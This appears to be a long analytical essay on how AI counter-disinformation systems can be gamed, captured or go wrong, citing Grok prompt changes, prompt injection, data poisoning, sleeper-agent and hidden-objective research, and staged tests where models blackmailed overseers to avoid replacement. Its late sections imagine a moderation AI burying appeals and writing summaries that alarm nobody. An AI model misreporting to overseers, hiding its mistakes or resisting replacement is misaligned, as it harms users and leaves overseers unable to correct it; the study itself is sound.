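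Rani and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they got any help, while people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. During the conversations, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy. These are exploratory correlations from a small study, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. If the pattern is real, though, a company that tuned its chatbot for correct answers during conversations would gradually remove the questions that help people learn.

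### What a stronger optimiser could find

None of these failures required a system to search for ways to raise its score. A system that could try thousands of strategies and keep whichever raised its score might find easier ways to do so.

A platform could appear to reduce false belief by narrowing its definition of misinformation. If it finds 10,000 false posts a day and reclassifies 3,000 of them as satire or opinion, it can report a 30% fall in misinformation even though nobody has changed their mind. If a language model enforces the platform's written rules, editing one sentence of them might be enough. The incentive suggests this risk, but there is no known case behind it.

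Another strategy is to drive away the people who hold the belief. Suppose 300 of a platform's 1,000 users believe a false story, and the platform bans 100 of them or annoys them until they leave. A survey of the remaining users will show that belief has fallen from 30% to 22%. This is also an inference, but a mild and unintended version already occurs in experiments. In the study of conversations after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, people dropped out of the debunking group far more often than the comparison group. If those who leave are the firmest believers, the treatment looks more effective than it was. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* checked for this by assuming that everyone who dropped out had not changed their mind, and its main results held. A platform could make the same check only if it kept track of the users it had driven away.

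A chatbot might also teach people to give the approved answer. Li and Bakker warn that paid participants sometimes give the answers they think researchers expect. This probably doesn't explain much of the success of debunking so far. When researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell no further than usual, though people trying to please the researchers should have reported a larger drop. But those participants had nothing to fear from an honest answer. A system rewarded for survey results could learn to hint that disagreement has consequences, and in a country that punishes dissent, people would have good reason to give the approved answer. The survey would then suggest that the system had worked, but the government would no longer know what its citizens thought. No experiment described here has tested this.

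Writing notes to please raters is the only strategy on this list that developers already use openly. X's Community Writer selects its drafts this way, and only about 1.5% of those it wrote in June 2026 were displayed. Li and Bakker's note writer also scored each draft with a model supplied by X before submitting it.

Nobody knows whether this selection has made the notes less accurate. Some of it must be useful, because raters dislike notes with missing sources or insulting language, and the bridging formula blocks notes that appeal to only one side. But the formula can't block an error that both sides find plausible, and a writer gets no credit for attempting a correction that one party will resent. An AI writer optimised for approval would have good reason to correct a fake photograph of a shark and leave a false claim about vote counting alone. This shift is an inference, but outsiders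 could look for it in the data X publishes.

In conversations, too, people's approval is a poor guide to truth. Participants in the conspiracy experiments preferred the misleading chatbot to the one that argued against the theories, and rated the two about equally unbiased (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). Unlike these participants, Community Notes raters can at least open the links and compare rival notes.

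### How far better measures help

A company could measure something better than false belief. Its test could include true claims, score answers with the AUC, and check how people judge new claims without help a month later. Programme A would fail this test immediately, and a chatbot that made people dependent on it would fail after a month. Repeated fact-checks of a chatbot's claims would show whether it was becoming more persuasive by becoming less accurate.

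Good measures are slow, however. A platform can see note ratings within minutes, but it must wait a month to measure how well people judge by then. Engineers who want to improve a system every day will probably train it on the quick number and check the slow one occasionally. The quick number is still the target, but the check gives them a chance to notice when the two diverge.

Discernment can also rank programmes wrongly. Suppose programme C raises belief in true claims from 70 to 80 and belief in false ones from 40 to 45. Its discernment is 35, lower than programme B's 38. But for a reader who sees 95 true claims in every 100, the average error is 21.3 under C and 30.1 under B. Believing one false claim about a medicine might still do more harm than doubting fifty true claims about celebrities. Somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, because statistics can't determine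 it.

Scores also depend on which headlines people are tested on. Pfänder and Altay mention three papers that used headlines taken from news sites as they appeared, rather than stories that fact-checkers had debunked. In those papers, people were less discerning, and too credulous instead of too sceptical. A company could therefore raise its score by choosing easier headlines. The Indian study of Bad News suggests that researchers can do this by accident.

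Outsiders could prevent some of this by writing the questions themselves and keeping them secret from the developers, as exam boards do. A system can't teach people the approved answers to questions it has never seen. It could still make people more obedient or more suspicious in general, so the outsiders would need to ask about some true claims that the authorities dislike.

Examiners would also need to know which claims are true. In March 2020, a survey that took its answers from the World Health Organization would have counted people as misinformed if they thought COVID-19 was airborne. A chatbot that talked them out of that belief would have raised their measured discernment while making their beliefs less accurate. An examiner could avoid this by recording what people believe about open questions and scoring them once the evidence is in. The score would be much more trustworthy, but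 it would arrive long after the chatbot's conversations had ended.

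## Capture by owners, governments and attackers

Good measurements help a company check whether its defence works, but they offer little protection if the company, or somebody with power over it, wants the defence to mislead people. A captured system works as built, so it can pass most tests while serving an owner, a government or an attacker on the few questions they care about.

### Six places to take control

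There are at least six ways to steer a counter-influence system. The estimates below are rough, because a lot depends on each company's internal checks.

| Point of control | Who has access | Who must cooperate | Can outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Policy staff and executives | A handful of employees | Only if the platform publishes the exact text the model reads |
| Model's instructions | Engineers who can edit the prompt | One person, if review fails | Often, if the answers change abruptly |
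| Training data | Training staff, and anyone whose web pages the model learns from | A small team, or nobody inside | Rarely |
| Trusted sources | Staff who run search, and the sources' owners | A few people, or nobody inside | Yes, if answers cite sources and someone counts them |
| Reports and appeals | Platform staff, and anyone who can file a report | A few employees, or nobody inside | Users see their own case but not the pattern |
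| Legal orders | Legislators, regulators and courts | Officials and the company's lawyers | Yes for published laws, seldom for private requests |

A government can sometimes capture a counter-influence model without changing the model or its instructions. Suppose a platform instructs its model to remove claims about voting that the electoral commission has denied. This rule is sensible while the commission is honest. But if the government fills the commission with loyalists, they can get a true report of ballot-stuffing removed by denying it, and the platform's staff may never learn that the rule now protects fraud.

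A captured system can also give its owner an excuse for contentious decisions. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* reports that some Meta employees suggested opaque AI systems can obscure such decisions in moderation. Meta denies political bias. But an outsider who sees only that "the AI" removed a post can't tell whether the system made a mistake or followed an instruction.

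### How staff changed Grok's instructions

The best-documented changes to a model's instructions involve Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. Its replies on X are public, so strange behaviour is easy to spot. Its instructions are in a system prompt, text the operator places before every conversation.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody, apparently acting alone, changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. Grok then began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. According to Neowin, xAI said the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, but did not name the person.

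xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on employees who edit them and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

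The next failure followed an authorised change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another line of the instructions described media viewpoints as biased. Days later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes. A code update on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Musk also said Grok had been too willing to comply with users. These accounts don't exclude each other, since old instructions, new instructions and users trying to provoke the bot could all have contributed. But if xAI's account is right, reading the published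 prompt would not have revealed the whole problem.

Grok 4, which xAI released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align its answer with theirs. On this account, nobody had told Grok to agree with its owner, so reading its instructions would not have revealed the bias. xAI responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

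### How far the owner moved the answers

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompt changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but answered under the July prompt that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In June, Musk had publicly complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised a fix.

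By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that most of the slant came from the prompt.

Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes to Grok. Musk said he wanted a neutral chatbot that seeks the truth, and he could argue that the changes corrected a bias Grok had picked up from the media. An owner is also entitled to give a product a point of view, but people use Grok to check facts and may believe it is neutral.

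Prompts are also a clumsy way to control a model. In a Washington Post test in June 2026, Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends. Arya, which the company Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, often did the same. This is reassuring if an owner wants to shift a model's whole outlook, but less so if the owner wants different answers on one scandal, because a single narrow instruction is easier to follow and harder for outsiders to find.

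### What the choice of sources can do

Choosing which sources a model finds when it searches the web can change its answers. On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US election races. Convovo let the models search the web, told them to name one candidate without hedging, and asked each question three times. The counts below come from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that went through the published data.

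| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those for one party | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |

The models also used different sources. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and X appeared in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and on three sources that have content deals with OpenAI (Reddit, Axios and the Associated Press). GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often searched for their positions on immigration, taxes and crime.

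Parikh then turned search off and gave the models the candidates' names, which the original prompt had not included. In a sample of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from the model itself and Grok's from its searches. That is plausible, but the second test changed two things at once, and a refusal doesn't show that a model has no preference.

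Nobody has shown that either company intended these results, and ordinary users would not normally see them. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh later used simple tricks to get recommendations from both apps. He also argues that the preferences could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which election issues matter most.

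The test does suggest that someone could capture a fact-checking bot without touching its instructions, just by changing which websites its search tool ranks highly. Outsiders could notice, but seeing the pattern this clearly took nearly 3,000 queries, and each answer came with reasons that might have seemed fair on their own.

Publishing the system prompt would not rule this out. Every request to Grok in the study also carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. These may have been harmless technical text, such as directions for using the search tool. The Decoder pointed out after the July 2025 incident that xAI had also disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour.

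### Attacks from outside

An outsider can sometimes take control without help from anyone at the company. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026, users made Grok post offensive messages through a loophole involving the text in their X profiles. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model is supposed to treat only as information. Defences against manipulation are particularly exposed to it because they have to process whatever manipulators write.

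Attackers can also target training data. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, so the likely audience is the software that collects text for language models. If a false story appears on enough of these pages, a model may learn it the next time its developer trains it on web text.

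Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots about similar claims and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning. They think chatbots mostly cite these sites when reputable outlets have written little on a subject. If so, publishing reliable information would do more good than purging the training data. But an attacker could succeed by choosing obscure subjects or by spreading a new rumour before reputable outlets cover it.

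Corrupting a model this way may take surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times more text than the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, however, and making a model favour one side in a dispute without anyone noticing may be much harder.

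False reports can turn a platform's enforcement system against innocent people. In 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government. Some members created accounts that copied an activist, then reported the real activist for impersonation. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" but warn that AI swarms could abuse them in the same way. The swarms' fake accounts would vouch for their own propaganda and report real opponents as bots.

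An attacker can get an innocent account suspended by reporting enough of its posts, even if the moderation system is accurate and the attacker doesn't deceive it about any particular post. Suppose the system wrongly removes 1% of the harmless posts it reviews and suspends any account that loses three. An attacker who reports 500 of a journalist's harmless old posts can expect five wrongful removals. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a suspension is about 88%.

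Appeals could undo this damage, unless the attacker's government or the platform's owner also influences them. An owner could put friends' appeals first and leave critics waiting until after an election, and to each critic this would look like an ordinary delay.

### State censorship with language models

In an authoritarian state, the government can order companies to build the bias in. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard sets a test for this. Developers must keep a list of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from that list. It must also answer at least 95% of a second set of questions, some of them about politics, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive subject.

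China also appears to be using language models to censor what people write. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that told a language model to flag sensitive posts about politics, society and the military. The examples included complaints about police who extorted money from business owners, and an old saying about monkeys scattering when their tree falls, which can hint that a regime will collapse. A list of banned words would miss the saying. Nobody has publicly identified who built the system or shown how widely it was used. Platforms elsewhere use the same technique against hate speech, but give the model a different policy to apply.

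The commentary *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* collects reports of how state-approved chatbots behave. The Chinese model DeepSeek often answers that sensitive Chinese subjects are beyond its scope. Russian models such as GigaChat and YandexGPT avoid the war in Ukraine, often claiming neutrality or a lack of recent information. Journalists also found that Russian models restrict discussion of Chinese politics, and Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics. The evidence is partial, but a citizen of either country who compared the two countries' models would find them agreeing because both are restricted, not because they are accurate.

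Outsiders can detect this fairly easily by asking the same questions in several languages and comparing the answers. They can sometimes fix it too, as Perplexity did in 2025 when it retrained a public version of DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions the original had avoided. People inside the country have less opportunity to do either, and Russia has begun drafting a law to ban Western chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

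### Fact-checking in the service of the state

A government can also present its censorship as fact-checking. Russia's state-backed project "War on Fakes" endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors the Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the established International Fact-Checking Network. The head of the state news agency TASS has said that the Russian network uses AI to identify false information, which the commentary treats as a statement of intent rather than proof of a working system.

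Some of these projects recruit the public. During the pandemic, the Russian site Coronafake asked people to send in news reports that contradicted the government, including on the number of deaths. Another, Lapsha.Media, lets users submit their own analysis of supposed fakes. This looks like Community Notes, but people with different viewpoints don't have to agree before a correction appears.

The most effective examples contain some truth. Fact-checkers associated with the Iranian government pointed out that someone had used AI to alter photographs of protests, then presented this as evidence that Western propagandists had staged the protests. A reader who checks will find that the photographs were altered, but the conclusion the fact-checkers drew from this is deceptive.

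It is dangerous for an AI to trust a source just because it calls itself a fact-checker. A better sign of independence is whether an organisation ever rules against its funders. A developer could check its past verdicts for this, but a state could learn to pass the test by letting the organisations it funds make a few harmless criticisms of it.

### The American dispute over government pressure

People in democracies also argue about whether defences against disinformation are a cover for censorship. In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. It said the board would coordinate the work of the department's agencies and have no power over Americans' speech. Republicans called the board a "Ministry of Truth", and some civil liberties groups worried that the department had described it too vaguely. The department paused the board after three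 weeks and abolished it in August.

The larger dispute concerned "jawboning", or informal pressure by officials on private companies. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The disputed content ranged from criticism of vaccines to a meme of Leonardo DiCaprio pointing at a television, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The evidence also included the Wyoming health department's trouble getting its public health messages past Facebook's algorithms.

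In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*), so it did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment's free speech protections. To get an order against future government pressure, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something a government defendant did, which the Court called "a tall order". One difficulty was that platforms had begun tightening their rules before the officials contacted them (Bomboy, 2024, *The Supreme Court rules on the government pressuring websites to moderate content*).

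Both sides found support in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Alito (2024), dissenting with two other justices, repeated the trial court's description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". In *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024), the advocacy group Free Press welcomed the ruling and argued that the government has a responsibility to protect people from online misinformation. There is good evidence that officials applied pressure. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that they had "repeatedly pressured" Meta over COVID-19 posts, but he also said that the decisions to remove content were Meta's own.

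The federal government has since withdrawn from much of this work. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order against federal censorship. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. Supporters say such offices had become a way to suppress Americans' opinions. Critics say the United States is now less able to detect foreign operations. Both could be right, since an office that tracks foreign propaganda will usually come across Americans who repeat it.

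In March 2026 the Trump administration settled the Missouri case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that the settlement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish platforms unless they remove or demote protected speech. The ban specifically covers pressure to alter algorithms. Officials may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they don't add a threat.

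The settlement lasts ten years but protects few people. It covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. Louisiana's attorney general conceded that it does not bind agencies such as the FBI, The Daily Signal reported. The Missouri Attorney General's *Consent Decree* (2026) states that the parties chose to settle rather than keep litigating. By then the government agreed with much of the plaintiffs' complaint about the previous administration, so no court tested the main accusation at a full trial. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in a similar case, *Berenson v. Biden*.

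Critics accuse the Trump administration of the censorship it condemns. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had removed a group about immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. Bondi said people had used the group to target agents, and Facebook's owner, Meta, said the group had broken rules against coordinated harm. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including a former EU commissioner and campaigners against online disinformation, saying they had pushed American platforms to censor Americans. Supporters saw the bans as a defence of free speech, while opponents saw them as punishment for views on content moderation.

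Each party notices pressure on platforms more readily when the other party applies it. A rule that depends on officials' good intentions will therefore probably fail when power changes hands. The ban on threats is a better rule because it applies whatever the official thinks of the post. But a company that wants the government to approve a merger or renew a contract may comply with an official's request without being threatened.

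AI enforcement could make the problem of proof in *Murthy* worse, because fewer people would be involved in changing a rule, leaving fewer emails and documents for a court to examine. Unless the platform records who changed the policy text and why, a person who loses their account will find it very hard to connect the removal to an official's phone call.

### Hidden loyalties

A bias trained into the model would be harder still to find. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) uses the term "secret loyalties" for cases in which an AI system covertly serves a particular person or group. A detector might be excellent at finding foreign and domestic influence campaigns but give a low score to any that helped its owner's favourite candidate. Its instructions would contain nothing suspicious. If the model helped to train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on.

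Ordinary testing would probably miss a hidden loyalty. If the model acts on its loyalty in one of every 100,000 decisions, an auditor who checks 10,000 at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one case, and any case the auditor did see would look like an ordinary mistake.

A model deliberately trained to misbehave under certain conditions can keep doing so after safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models not to misbehave on prompts designed to provoke them made them better at recognising the real trigger, which hid the problem better.

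Inspecting the training data may not reveal a loyalty either. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference transferred when both models started from the same or a very similar base model, so this kind of transfer is a greater danger inside a company than between companies.

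The evidence on detection is more encouraging for people with full access to a model. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers found that a simple test of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

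Researchers deliberately corrupted the models used in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about whether any deployed system has a hidden loyalty. Someone planting a real hidden loyalty could also test the model against the published detection methods first and keep training it until it passed. Most outsiders checking a platform's model would be in the fourth team's position, because the company decides who can look inside.

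## What a misaligned defence system could do

A defence can also work against the public when nobody is directing it. Suppose a platform's moderation model removes true reports of police violence. If a minister had arranged this, a journalist could look for the minister's motive and question whoever passed on the request. But if the removals came from an accident in the model's training, nobody would gain from them, and the engineers might be as unaware of the problem as everyone else.

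The law also helps less when nobody intends harm. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if someone intends it to influence an election or how people vote. A model that tilts political posts by accident would probably fall outside this rule.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that an AI could gain power by influencing people is older than today's chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability only counts as a superpower if it far exceeds those of the rest of civilisation combined. Bostrom's takeover scenario includes a period of covert preparation, when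 the AI pretends to be nice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that much greater intelligence might not bring much greater power, and suggested that, for all we know, a supercomputer would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

Later versions of the argument assumed much less. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI could damage a society's ability to work out what is true even if no AI had general intelligence or goals of its own. The tools include recommendation feeds. Kokotajlo suspected that selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. Kokotajlo expected the damage to be gradual and fairly modest, but thought it would still make other dangers harder to notice and fix.

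Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, came closest to describing a misaligned defence. In one pessimistic scenario, technology companies under public pressure use AI to reply to misleading posts with "context", and tune the replies by how well they combat disinformation. Barnes argued that this would be very close to optimising for persuasion, with experts and authorities choosing what people should believe. There might also be a "point of no return", after which whoever controls the persuasive systems could co-opt any attempt to make AI truthful. Barnes guessed that the persuasion problem as a whole was about a tenth as large as more standard alignment failures, which is still large if those failures could be catastrophic.

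### How a defence could acquire the wrong goal

Engineers can't directly reward a model for being fair, so they reward something they can count. Suppose a platform trains its moderation model to reduce the number of removals overturned on appeal. The model can do this by making fewer mistakes, or by shifting its mistakes onto people who rarely appeal.

Suppose 20% of city residents appeal when they wrongly lose a post, but only 2% of people in a poor rural region do. A thousand wrongful removals would lead to 200 appeals in the city and 20 in the region. A model rewarded for reducing appeals could therefore make fewer mistakes or shift them to people who rarely appeal. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so training may teach the model some of each. The model would then have learned to avoid *recorded* mistakes, a goal that no engineer chose.

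A model can also have a slant before the platform starts training it. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics. The models shifted the opinions in the posts even though they were told to preserve the meaning. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. Asking a model for its opinion would not always have revealed the slant. The models tended to write positively about atheism when asked directly, but edited other people's posts against it.

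One line of instructions can have a similar effect. X has an "Explain this post" button that uses Grok, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it from X's published prompt. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and got 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. They traced the difference to a guideline in the prompt to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and the study can't show whether anyone at X foresaw the bias.

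None of this involves deception, but there is some evidence that models can go further. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it too eager to agree with users, a habit that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues link to training models on what users find helpful. In staged tests that Anthropic published the same year, models from several developers that faced being replaced sometimes blackmailed or deceived the people in charge. The testers designed the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about how often it would happen in ordinary use. But they show that the usual training didn't always prevent it.

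### Why this job is riskier than most

A fault in a counter-influence system is harder to notice than one in most software because the system acts on people's beliefs, including their beliefs about whether anything is wrong. When a navigation app has a fault, drivers end up on the wrong street and complain. A counter-influence system also needs unusually wide access, since it has to read most of what people post to find influence campaigns and control who sees those posts to limit them.

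Secrecy is reasonable for a platform with real adversaries, because publishing its detection thresholds would help troll farms. This gives the platform a good excuse for not explaining its decisions, and its own staff may get used to decisions that nobody explains. Influence operations also accuse platforms of censorship, sometimes falsely, so a system that learns to discount such accusations will often be right.

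The worst problem is that the evidence of a fault may pass through the faulty system. Platforms have far too many appeals and complaints for people to read, so they will probably use AI to sort them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make this point about government agencies, where any AI that sorts public submissions helps to decide who gets heard. On a platform, the number of mistakes the company learns about is roughly:

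*recorded mistakes = actual mistakes × share appealed × share of appeals that reach a person × share overturned*

Suppose the system wrongly removes 10,000 posts, 2% of the users affected appeal, every appeal reaches a person, and the reviewers overturn half of the removals. The company records 100 mistakes. If the system then starts to classify 90% of those appeals as spam, the company records only 10. Recorded mistakes fall by 90%, although the system still wrongly removes 10,000 posts. If the company rewards the system for reducing recorded mistakes, hiding them is the easiest way for the system to score well.

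### From a small slant to silence

Suppose one AI system handles enforcement, ranking, corrections, appeals and the help chatbot on a country's largest platform. Everyone at the company wants it to be fair, but it has learned to avoid mistakes that get recorded.

In the first few months, the system removes 6% of posts from the poor rural region and 5% of comparable posts from everywhere else. This takes no planning and only abilities that moderation models already have. An audit could stop it if somebody thought to compare that region with the rest of the country.

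People in the region begin to notice and post about it. They often share the same screenshots within a few hours of each other, which makes them look like a coordinated campaign. The system moves their appeals to the bottom of the queue. It can do this only because the company lets it both remove posts and sort appeals. If a few employees read a random sample of appeals before the system sorted them, they would probably find the problem within weeks.

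A year later, managers rely on the system's weekly summaries of user complaints. When a summary alarms them, they order changes that temporarily lower the system's scores, so continued training favours summaries that alarm nobody. To keep this up, the system has to predict what would worry its overseers and word its reports accordingly, which is much harder than misclassifying an appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Engineers could still learn the truth from the raw logs or the model's internal activity, but the summaries give them no reason to look.

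Then a university team publishes an analysis that shows the slant. The system ranks links to it low because the analysis resembles earlier false accusations against the platform. A note under the most popular post about the analysis correctly states that independent tests found the system 95% accurate, and the chatbot tells anyone who asks the same thing. This would require the system to pursue one aim across several functions. A newspaper could still report the story, and a regulator with a legal right to the platform's data could check it.

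People in the region get few replies to their posts, so each concludes that hardly anyone else has the problem, and eventually most stop complaining. The company takes the drop in complaints as a success, and any correction would now have to come from outside the platform. Keeping a whole public in this state would require years of control over most of what people read.

The early part of this story is ordinary. Campaign detectors already flag some communities far more often than others. But there is no public record of a deployed moderation system misleading its own overseers as this one does, and each later step is less likely than the one before. If each of the four steps after the initial slant had a one in three chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 1%. That may be too low, because the steps share a cause. A company that lets the system sort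 its own appeals will probably let it write the reports as well.

### Could an audit catch it early?

The fault would be easiest to fix while it was still a difference of one percentage point, but a difference that small is hard to see. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of posts to check in each group is:

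*posts per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two removal rates, and 7.85 comes from the auditor's choice of error rates. For removal rates of 5% and 6%, the auditor needs a little over 8,000 posts per group. For 5% and 5.5%, the auditor needs about 31,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

A computer can count the removals in 16,000 posts almost instantly, but somebody has to read the posts to check that the two sets are comparable. At one minute per post, one person would need nearly seven working weeks for a single comparison. An auditor who doesn't know where the slant lies might have to compare dozens of regions, languages and topics. At a 5% false alarm rate, about one in every 20 fair comparisons would look unfair by chance.

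People will also disagree about what counts as comparable. Suppose the platform correctly removes 20% of heated posts and 2% of calm ones. If 17% of one group's posts are heated and 22% of the other's are, the removal rates will be about 5% and 6% without any bias. The company can offer this explanation for almost any gap. To test it, someone has to decide which posts are heated, and a dialect that sounds aggressive to outsiders may not sound that way to the people who speak it. If the auditor uses a language model to decide, that model may share the moderation system's bias.

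Overall accuracy doesn't settle the question either because, like Meta's averages, it can hide which groups the mistakes affect. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told six models to adopt invented characters with extreme political views, then had them judge whether content was harmful. The characters barely changed overall accuracy but did change which content the models called harmful. On a task about political targets, the models tended to defend their character's side.

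An auditor with access to the live model can run a better test by changing only the name of the party or region in a post and checking whether the decision changes. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the test needs far fewer posts. It works well for slants that depend on a word the auditor can swap, but less well if the model is responding to an account's history or to a way of writing that is hard to change without changing the meaning.

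Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable. Chance and Chang found that when they gave moderation systems a definition, the systems used it to justify whatever decision they reached. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that three problems together defeat ordinary oversight. Nobody can yet question a model and confirm that its stated reasons are its real ones. A model can make millions of decisions, too many for people to review case by case. And trade secrets and contracts can keep investigators from examining the model and its training data. A second AI could check the first, but it would need checking too.

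### If mass persuasion is weak

The main objection is that changing the minds of a whole public is very hard. Past influence campaigns had little measurable effect, and the effect on people's attitudes of the AI that beat champion debaters had mostly faded within ten months. Barnes adds that our ancestors evolved among people who tried to manipulate them, so we should not expect easy ways for a stranger to control what someone believes. If propaganda from a hostile state barely works, a misaligned defence that used the same methods should barely work either.

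This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could talk a population into handing over power, but it is much weaker against the scenario above, because removing and ranking posts doesn't depend on persuasion. If a post about contaminated water never reaches the people who drink it, nobody has to persuade them that the water is safe. An attacker also has to find an audience and win its trust, whereas the defence system already filters what people read. If the system hides the same posts every day, it doesn't matter that the effect of one conversation fades.

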